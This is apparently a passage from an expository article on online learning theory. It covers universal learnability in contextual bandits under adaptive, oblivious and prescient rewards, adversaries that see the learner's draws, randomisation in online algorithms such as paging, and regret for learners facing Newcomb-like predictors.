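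C5 is necessary because an adaptive opponent can punish experiments more harshly than a memoryless one. The kettle again earns 0.75 and the lamp 0 or 1, but once the shop shows a customer the lamp in a round where sales are possible, she never buys anything again. The shop learns her taste but can never use it, so each experiment loses 0.25 on average and brings no later gain.

The opponent also controls which rounds allow sales. At scale i, only rounds in S(i) allow them. The opponent raises the scale by at most one in each new stretch, and lowers it whenever experiments reach a share of 1/(4ⁱ(i + 1)) of all rounds, which is one in 256 at scale 3. Under a consistent rule, the share of experiments must fall to zero, so the scale rises without limit, at a pace that depends on the rule.

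The shop's caution in trying the lamp therefore determines a schedule. If the process is not in C5, no schedule preserves C1, so there are smaller and smaller sets of contexts that still account for at least some fixed share of the rounds with sales. In each set, the shop has tried the lamp on almost nobody, though about half the customers would have preferred it. The opponent fixes the tosses in one set after another, as it did with the towns, so the average regret never vanishes.

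C5 contains C1 and every deterministic C2 process, and no single rule works for all of these. The rule for C5 therefore needs its switching times set in advance, using outside knowledge of the contexts. The times need not be exact, because if one schedule works for a process, any slower one works too. But no schedule is slow enough for every process in C5, since a rule using it would be optimistically universal, and no such rule exists.

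For memoryless and oblivious rewards, the exact conditions for learnability lie between C5 and C2. Every process learnable under oblivious rewards must satisfy C6, a stricter condition than C2. Blanchard and colleagues posed finding the exact conditions for both models as an open question in 2023, and it is unclear whether anyone has answered it since.

### Accepting a small fixed loss

The impossibility disappears if the shop tolerates some regret. For every ε > 0, Blanchard and colleagues give a single rule whose limsup average regret is at most ε under every C2 process, even when rewards are adaptive. The rule generalises for the first M appearances of each context and personalises after that, so it needs no schedule.

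The first part works because the first M appearances satisfy C1. In the second part, every context has already appeared M times, so there are at most T/M different ones, and the cost of learning about each is spread over many rounds. For K actions, it is enough to choose

M ≥ 256 K² (ln K)² / ε⁴.

With two products and a tolerance of 0.1 sales per customer, the proof requires M to be about 4.9 million appearances of each context. A much smaller M may be enough in practice.

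The theorem shows that no way of lowering ε over time by raising M works for every process. M must grow without limit, or the guarantee still allows a fixed loss. But for any pace set in advance, there is a process on which M grows too fast, so the shop generalises where it should personalise. A rule that adjusted M by watching its own results would again face the choice between the safe kettle and the uncertain lamp. Blanchard and colleagues note that this gives another proof that *model selection*, here the choice of how rich a set of policies to compete with, is impossible in general for contextual bandits. Other researchers had proved this earlier with a different construction, answering an open problem from 2020.

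### Where changing rewards cost nothing

The safe-and-uncertain construction works only when the shop must choose between two strategies. In several other settings, one strategy covers every learnable process, so changing rewards make no difference. The table covers the memoryless, oblivious and adaptive models, with at least two actions and rewards between 0 and 1 unless noted otherwise.

| Setting | Learnable if rewards are stationary | Learnable if rewards change | One rule for changing rewards? |
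|---|---|---|---|
| Finitely many actions, non-atomic measure on contexts | C2 | more than C1, less than C2 | no |
| Finitely many actions, no such measure | C2 | C2 | yes |
| Countably infinite actions | C1 | C1 | yes |
| Uncountably many actions | nothing | nothing | – |
| Countably many actions, unbounded rewards | finitely many distinct contexts | finitely many distinct contexts | yes |

If the possible contexts form a countable list, such as account numbers, no non-atomic measure exists. Every C2 process therefore visits few distinct contexts relative to T, so personalisation is always enough. With countably infinite actions, personalisation fails even under stationary rewards. For example, if customer k comes only k times, the shop may never find the one product she wants. Only C1 processes are learnable in this case, and generalisation is enough for all of them. With uncountably many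 actions, every rule fails on the secret-shade example, as it did for large reward classes.

Smoothness can help with large action sets. Suppose similar shades have similar expected rewards, with the same limit on the difference for all customers and rounds. Suppose also that for any given distance, some finite set of shades comes within that distance of all the others. Blanchard and colleagues show that the results for finitely many actions then hold here too. These include the negative results, so for contexts such as incomes there is again no optimistically universal rule when rewards change.

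Full information removes the conflict for a different reason. If the shop sees after each visit what both products would have earned, it learns each customer's toss on her first visit while still showing her the kettle. It doesn't need to experiment, and it can show her the better product from the second visit on.

*Universal Regression with Adversarial Responses* (2022) studies this setting as a prediction problem, in which the learner sees the correct answer after each round. Under mild conditions, which yes-or-no answers meet, the context processes that are learnable when an adversary chooses the answers are the same as those learnable when a fixed function determines them. This class is C2, and one optimistically universal rule handles both kinds of answers. The universal method therefore fails only when changing rewards are combined with bandit feedback.

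*A Theory of Optimistically Universal Online Learnability for General Concept Classes* (2025) returns to full information and a limited benchmark, using a given class of functions instead of all measurable functions, as in the theory of VC and Littlestone dimensions. It examines which classes have an optimistically universal rule and which are learnable under every process.

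## Rewards that depend on the future

If an opponent knows which customers will come, the rewards are prescient, and learning is still possible under many context processes. If the opponent knows which product the shop has just drawn, no learner can guarantee sublinear regret. If it can only predict the probabilities the shop will use for its next draw, a learner can still achieve low regret, but a learner that aims for low regret can lose almost all the reward it could have earned.

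### Knowing which customers will come

When there are finitely many actions and the contexts are quantities such as incomes, Blanchard and colleagues proved that C5 is necessary and sufficient for learning any policy under adaptive rewards. C5 requires a schedule for counting more and more repeat visits without violating C1. It is also sufficient for prescient rewards, because once we fix the list of customers, a prescient reward law varies only with the round and the action, and the bandit algorithms inside the learning rule for C5 work for every such law. The strongest known necessary condition for prescient rewards is C7, a stricter version of C6, which is necessary for oblivious rewards.

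Both conditions limit how suddenly a rare group of customers can take over. As before, S(p) counts each context once in each of the 2ᵖ parts of a doubling stretch. Write Nₚ(A; s, u) for the number of rounds in S(p), from s up to but not including u, whose context is in the set A. Call A *δ-rare* if, at every scale p, the expected limsup of Nₚ(A; 1, T)/T is at most δ. For every ε > 0, C6 requires a δ > 0 such that, at every scale p and from some round T₀ onwards,

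E[Nₚ(A; τ, 2τ)/(2τ)] ≤ ε

for every δ-rare set A and every starting round τ ≥ T₀ that an observer could choose from the contexts seen so far. T₀ may depend on the scale, but δ may not. C6 also includes a weaker condition, C4: for disjoint sets A₁, A₂, …, the expected long-run share of Aᵢ at scale i must tend to zero. The process with the towns fails C4.

Blanchard and colleagues construct a process that satisfies C4 but not C6. It runs in periods, each as long as all the time before it. In every eighth period, all incomes lie in thin stripes that cover an eighth of the income scale. New customers arrive during the first eighth of the period and then return seven times. In every 1,024th period, the stripes cover 1/1,024 of the scale, and each customer comes 1,024 times. Other periods use other powers of two in the same way. The stripes get finer each time, so no fixed set of incomes receives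 a share greater than its total length in the long run, at any scale. Yet at the end of each 1,024th period, about half of all rounds so far had incomes in a set of length 1/1,024.

An oblivious opponent can exploit this with the safe kettle and the uncertain lamp. The opponent allows sales only during one such period and only to customers in the stripes. A consistent shop must almost stop trying the lamp. The opponent then fixes the tosses permanently and waits for a period with narrower stripes. Because each set of stripes is rare in the long run, the sets already used leave enough fresh customers. For any process that satisfies C4 but not C6, the proof gives an average regret that keeps returning to at least ε/512 in expectation.

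The opponent must start allowing sales when the damaging period begins, so it has to recognise that moment from past customers alone. In the example this is easy because the periods begin on known dates. A prescient opponent can always do it, because it can search the complete list of customers for the worst moment. C7 therefore replaces the bound in C6 with

E[sup over T′ ≥ T₀ of Nₚ(A; 1, T′)/T′] ≤ ε.

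The printed formula has T inside the average, but the argument only works with T′. Blanchard and colleagues prove that every process learnable under prescient rewards satisfies C7.

An opponent with the complete list of past and future customers can do much better than one who sees only past customers. Suppose a fad brings in customers from one town, who make up 1/1,024 of all customers in the first period. Before each later period, a coin toss decides whether the town's share doubles or the fad ends for good. The fad also ends after the share reaches 100%. However long an opponent who sees only past customers waits, the town's share in the period it picks averages at most 1/1,024, because the risk of the fad ending offsets the chance of doubling. An opponent with the complete list can pick the peak, which averages 6/1,024, at least six times as much. This advantage grows without limit as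 the starting share gets smaller.

The proof for prescient rewards does not carry over to oblivious ones. Blanchard and colleagues could not show that C7 is necessary for oblivious rewards, and they doubt that C6 and C7 are equivalent in general.

They leave open whether C5 equals C7, and no answer appears to have been published as of early December 2026. If the two are equal, C5 is the exact condition for prescient rewards too, so the same context processes are learnable under adaptive and prescient rewards. The exact conditions for memoryless and oblivious rewards would remain open, because C6 could still be weaker than C5. Using the rounds T₀ from C7 as the switching times in C5 is an obvious way to try to prove equality, but it may fail because C7 bounds an average at each scale separately, while the schedule in C5 runs through all scales. A set that exceeds its bound in 1% of outcomes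 at each scale might exceed it at some scale in almost every outcome.

### Knowing the current draw

Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi explain that randomising works because it lets the learner surprise the adversary. If a competitor sees which product the shop has drawn before it settles the rewards, it can make that product fail and every other product sell. The shop then sells nothing, whatever probabilities it used. With K products, its regret is at least (1 − 1/K)T, even with full information. A schedule written in advance can force the same regret on a deterministic shop.

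*Optimal anytime regret with two experts* (2020) compares opponents who also choose when the game ends. An opponent who sees none of the learner's draws can force regret of order √t. One who sees only past draws can force regret of order √(t log log t), which is larger by a factor of only about 1.6 after a million rounds, ignoring constants. An opponent who sees the current draw can easily force linear regret.

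Some learners don't need to choose at random. If an investor puts 70% of a dollar into one stock and 30% into another, an opponent who knows the split knows the investor's whole decision. The shop needs randomness because it can't show a fraction of a product. *Adversaries in Online Learning Revisited* (2021) calls an algorithm strong if its guarantee holds against an opponent who knows its current output, and weak if the guarantee requires the opponent not to know it. Exponential weighting is strong when it outputs the weighted average of the options, but only weak when it picks one option at random, using the weights as probabilities. As a rule of thumb, the paper counts deterministic methods that work against adversaries, such as online gradient descent, as strong, and methods that inherently need randomness, such as follow the perturbed leader, as weak.

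An opponent that acts after the learner draws an action can do less harm if it can change only the reward the learner observes. In *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026), the opponent sees the chosen action and its true reward, then alters the number the learner observes. Regret still counts the true rewards, so the opponent can mislead the learner but cannot change what it has already earned. The usual adaptive model doesn't cover this case, because the alteration depends on the action just drawn.

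### The adaptive offline adversary

A related theorem about online algorithms describes when randomness is useless. An online algorithm must answer each request before it sees the next. In paging, for example, a computer keeps K pages of data in fast memory. When a program requests a page that is not there, the algorithm must choose which page to remove. An algorithm is *c-competitive* if its expected cost is at most c times the adversary's expected cost, plus a constant.

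Ben-David, Borodin and colleagues (1994), in *On the Power of Randomization in Online Algorithms*, define three adversaries.

- An *oblivious* adversary writes all the requests in advance and pays the lowest possible cost of answering them.
- An *adaptive online* adversary chooses each request after seeing the algorithm's earlier answers, but must give its own answer to each request immediately.
- An *adaptive offline* adversary chooses its requests in the same way, but answers them at the end, at the lowest possible cost.

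If some randomised algorithm is c-competitive against every adaptive offline adversary, then some deterministic algorithm is also c-competitive. The theorem assumes that the number of possible answers is finite and that each adversary stops after a bounded number of requests.

The proof treats the problem as a game between a requester and an answerer. Suppose the requester had a strategy that pushed every deterministic algorithm above the permitted cost. A randomised algorithm is a random choice among deterministic ones, so its average cost would also be too high, which contradicts the assumption. The requester therefore has no winning strategy, so the answerer can reply to each request in a way that still leaves the requester without one. Always replying this way is a deterministic algorithm.

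In paging with 100 pages in fast memory, no deterministic algorithm has a competitive ratio below 100. A randomised algorithm achieves a ratio of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/100, or about 5.2, against oblivious adversaries. By the theorem, no randomised algorithm can have a ratio below 100 against adaptive offline adversaries.

By a second theorem, if an algorithm is c-competitive against adaptive online adversaries, and some algorithm is d-competitive against oblivious ones, then the first algorithm is cd-competitive against adaptive offline ones, up to the additive constant. Removing a random page has a ratio of 100 against adaptive online adversaries, so its ratio against adaptive offline ones is at most about 519, and an adversary can force that ratio.

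The first theorem guarantees that a deterministic algorithm exists, but not that it is computable. Ben-David and colleagues cite a game in which a computable randomised algorithm is 1-competitive, but no computable deterministic algorithm has a finite competitive ratio.

An adaptive offline adversary sees past answers but not the current draw. It can still gain the same advantage because a later request may change the cost of an earlier answer. In one of the paper's examples, the second request determines the cost of the first answer, so the adversary waits for that answer and then gives it a high cost. The shop would face the same problem if it had to make each recommendation before the customer's rewards were final. In bandit theory's adaptive model, the opponent must fix the rewards before the draw, so Exp3's guarantee does not conflict with the theorem.

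### Newcomb's problem, repeated

An opponent can also predict the learner's policy, meaning its probability of choosing each action. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, in which a player may take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing 1,000 dollars. The opaque box contains 1,000,000 dollars if a predictor expects the player to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes the dilemma as a conflict between dominance and expected utility. Taking both boxes pays 1,000 dollars more whatever the opaque box contains, but players who take only the opaque box usually find the million in it.

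Suppose the game is repeated, and the predictor is always right about players who make the same choice every round. Ordinary regret compares the player's rewards with what a fixed alternative would have earned from the same boxes, with their contents unchanged. The policy regret of Arora and colleagues instead uses the contents the predictor would have chosen if the player had followed the alternative from the start.

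| Habit | Earnings per round | Ordinary regret per round | Policy regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always one box | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Always both boxes | 1,000 | 0 | 999,000 |

Over a million rounds, the first habit earns a trillion dollars and has an ordinary regret of a billion dollars, while the second earns only a billion dollars but has no ordinary regret.

This conflict resembles the one with tit-for-tat, except that the predictor responds to the learner's current odds of taking one box instead of its past moves. For a given algorithm, the history determines these odds, so a predictor with a copy of the algorithm fits the adaptive model. Suppose the learner takes one box with probability q, and the predictor fills the opaque box with the same probability. The learner then earns 1,000 + 999,000q per round on average, which is highest at q = 1. But each time it takes one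 box, its ordinary regret against always taking both grows by 1,000.

Exp3's guarantee holds here after rescaling the payoffs. Over a million rounds, the guarantee does not force Exp3 to take both boxes, because the extra 1,000 from taking both is so small compared with the million in the other box. Over a billion rounds, Exp3 can take one box at most 5.3% of the time on average, so it earns less than 54,000 per round.

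Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer criticise regret as a standard of rationality for this reason in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023). In their version, a learner who takes the first action with probability p earns 1/4 + p/2 + p(1 − p)/4 on average. This average rises from 1/4 at p = 0 to 3/4 at p = 1, yet minimising regret requires p = 0. They also consider a case where both actions give the same reward in every round but that reward depends on p, as in Newcomb's problem without the transparent box. Every learner then has zero regret, including one that never earns anything.

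### Which policies learning can reach

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies learners whose rewards depend on both their action and their policy. In one example, other drivers may cut in front of a self-driving car more often if they know that this type of car rarely takes risks. A trial that picks a careful or aggressive style at random each day would miss this effect, because other drivers would not know which style the car was using.

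The paper studies *value-based* learners, which estimate the reward of each action and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. Bell and colleagues prove that if such a learner's policy converges, and its estimates become accurate for that policy, then the limit must be *strongly ratifiable*, meaning that every action the policy takes with positive probability has the highest expected reward, given that the learner follows this policy. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes pays 1,000 more than taking one under any fixed policy, so the only strongly ratifiable policy is to take both. A learner that keeps exploring therefore cannot converge to the best policy.

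If the learner stops trying some actions, its estimates for them may stay wrong. The policy it converges to then only has to be *weakly ratifiable*, meaning that all actions the policy takes with positive probability have equal expected rewards. Always taking one box satisfies this because it uses only one action. A learner can therefore converge to the best policy if it stops exploring before it discovers that taking both boxes pays more.

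These theorems apply only if the policy converges. A learner that never settles can do much better than one that settles on taking both boxes. Suppose a learner estimates rewards by plain averages, explores in a shrinking share of rounds, and has long been taking one box. Each exploratory choice of both boxes pays about 1,000 more than usual, so taking both eventually has the higher average and the learner switches. The predictor then leaves the opaque box empty, and a single payment of 1,000 usually lowers that average enough to make the learner switch back. Roughly 999 exploratory choices are needed to offset each loss. The learner keeps switching forever, but it takes one box in nearly every round, and its average earnings approach 1,000,000.

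This outcome is consistent with Bell and colleagues' results on long-run frequencies. If the action frequencies of a learner of this kind converge, every action with a positive long-run frequency must give the same reward when the learner always plays it. Always taking one box pays 1,000,000 and always taking both pays 1,000, so the frequencies cannot converge to a mixture of the two.

Convergence can also fail when the best policy is ratifiable. In *Death in Damascus*, a traveller chooses between Damascus and Aleppo, and Death independently chooses a city with the same probabilities as the traveller. Tossing a fair coin gives the traveller the best possible chance of survival, 50%. If Death could see how the coin landed, the traveller would never survive. The fair coin is also the only strongly ratifiable policy, but an ε-greedy learner cannot converge to it, because it picks the action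 with the highest estimate in all but a small, shrinking share of rounds and so never uses equal odds.

A *softmax* learner can mix, because it gives similar odds to actions with similar estimates. In simulations of a version where meeting Death in Aleppo is only half as bad, softmax learners reliably found the best policy, going to Aleppo two-thirds of the time, if they reduced their randomness slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues construct a problem with three actions in which even these learners almost surely never converge. The only strongly ratifiable policy in that problem is to choose all three actions equally often, and learning pushes the odds away from this policy when they are near it. A strongly ratifiable policy always exists when rewards vary continuously with the policy, but the learner may be unable to reach it.

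The form of the prediction matters too. Suppose the predictor foresees each action itself with 99% accuracy, even when the learner randomises. Taking one box then pays 990,000 on average, and taking both pays 11,000. To the learner, this looks like an ordinary bandit with stationary rewards, and UCB1 learns to take one box.

When the predictor responds instead to the learner's odds of choosing each action, the learner can estimate the value of whole policies. In Newcomb's problem, it could take one box for ten rounds, take both for ten rounds, and then stick with whichever earned more. Bell and colleagues report that in earlier studies, learners that assign values directly to policies usually converged to the best policy among those considered.
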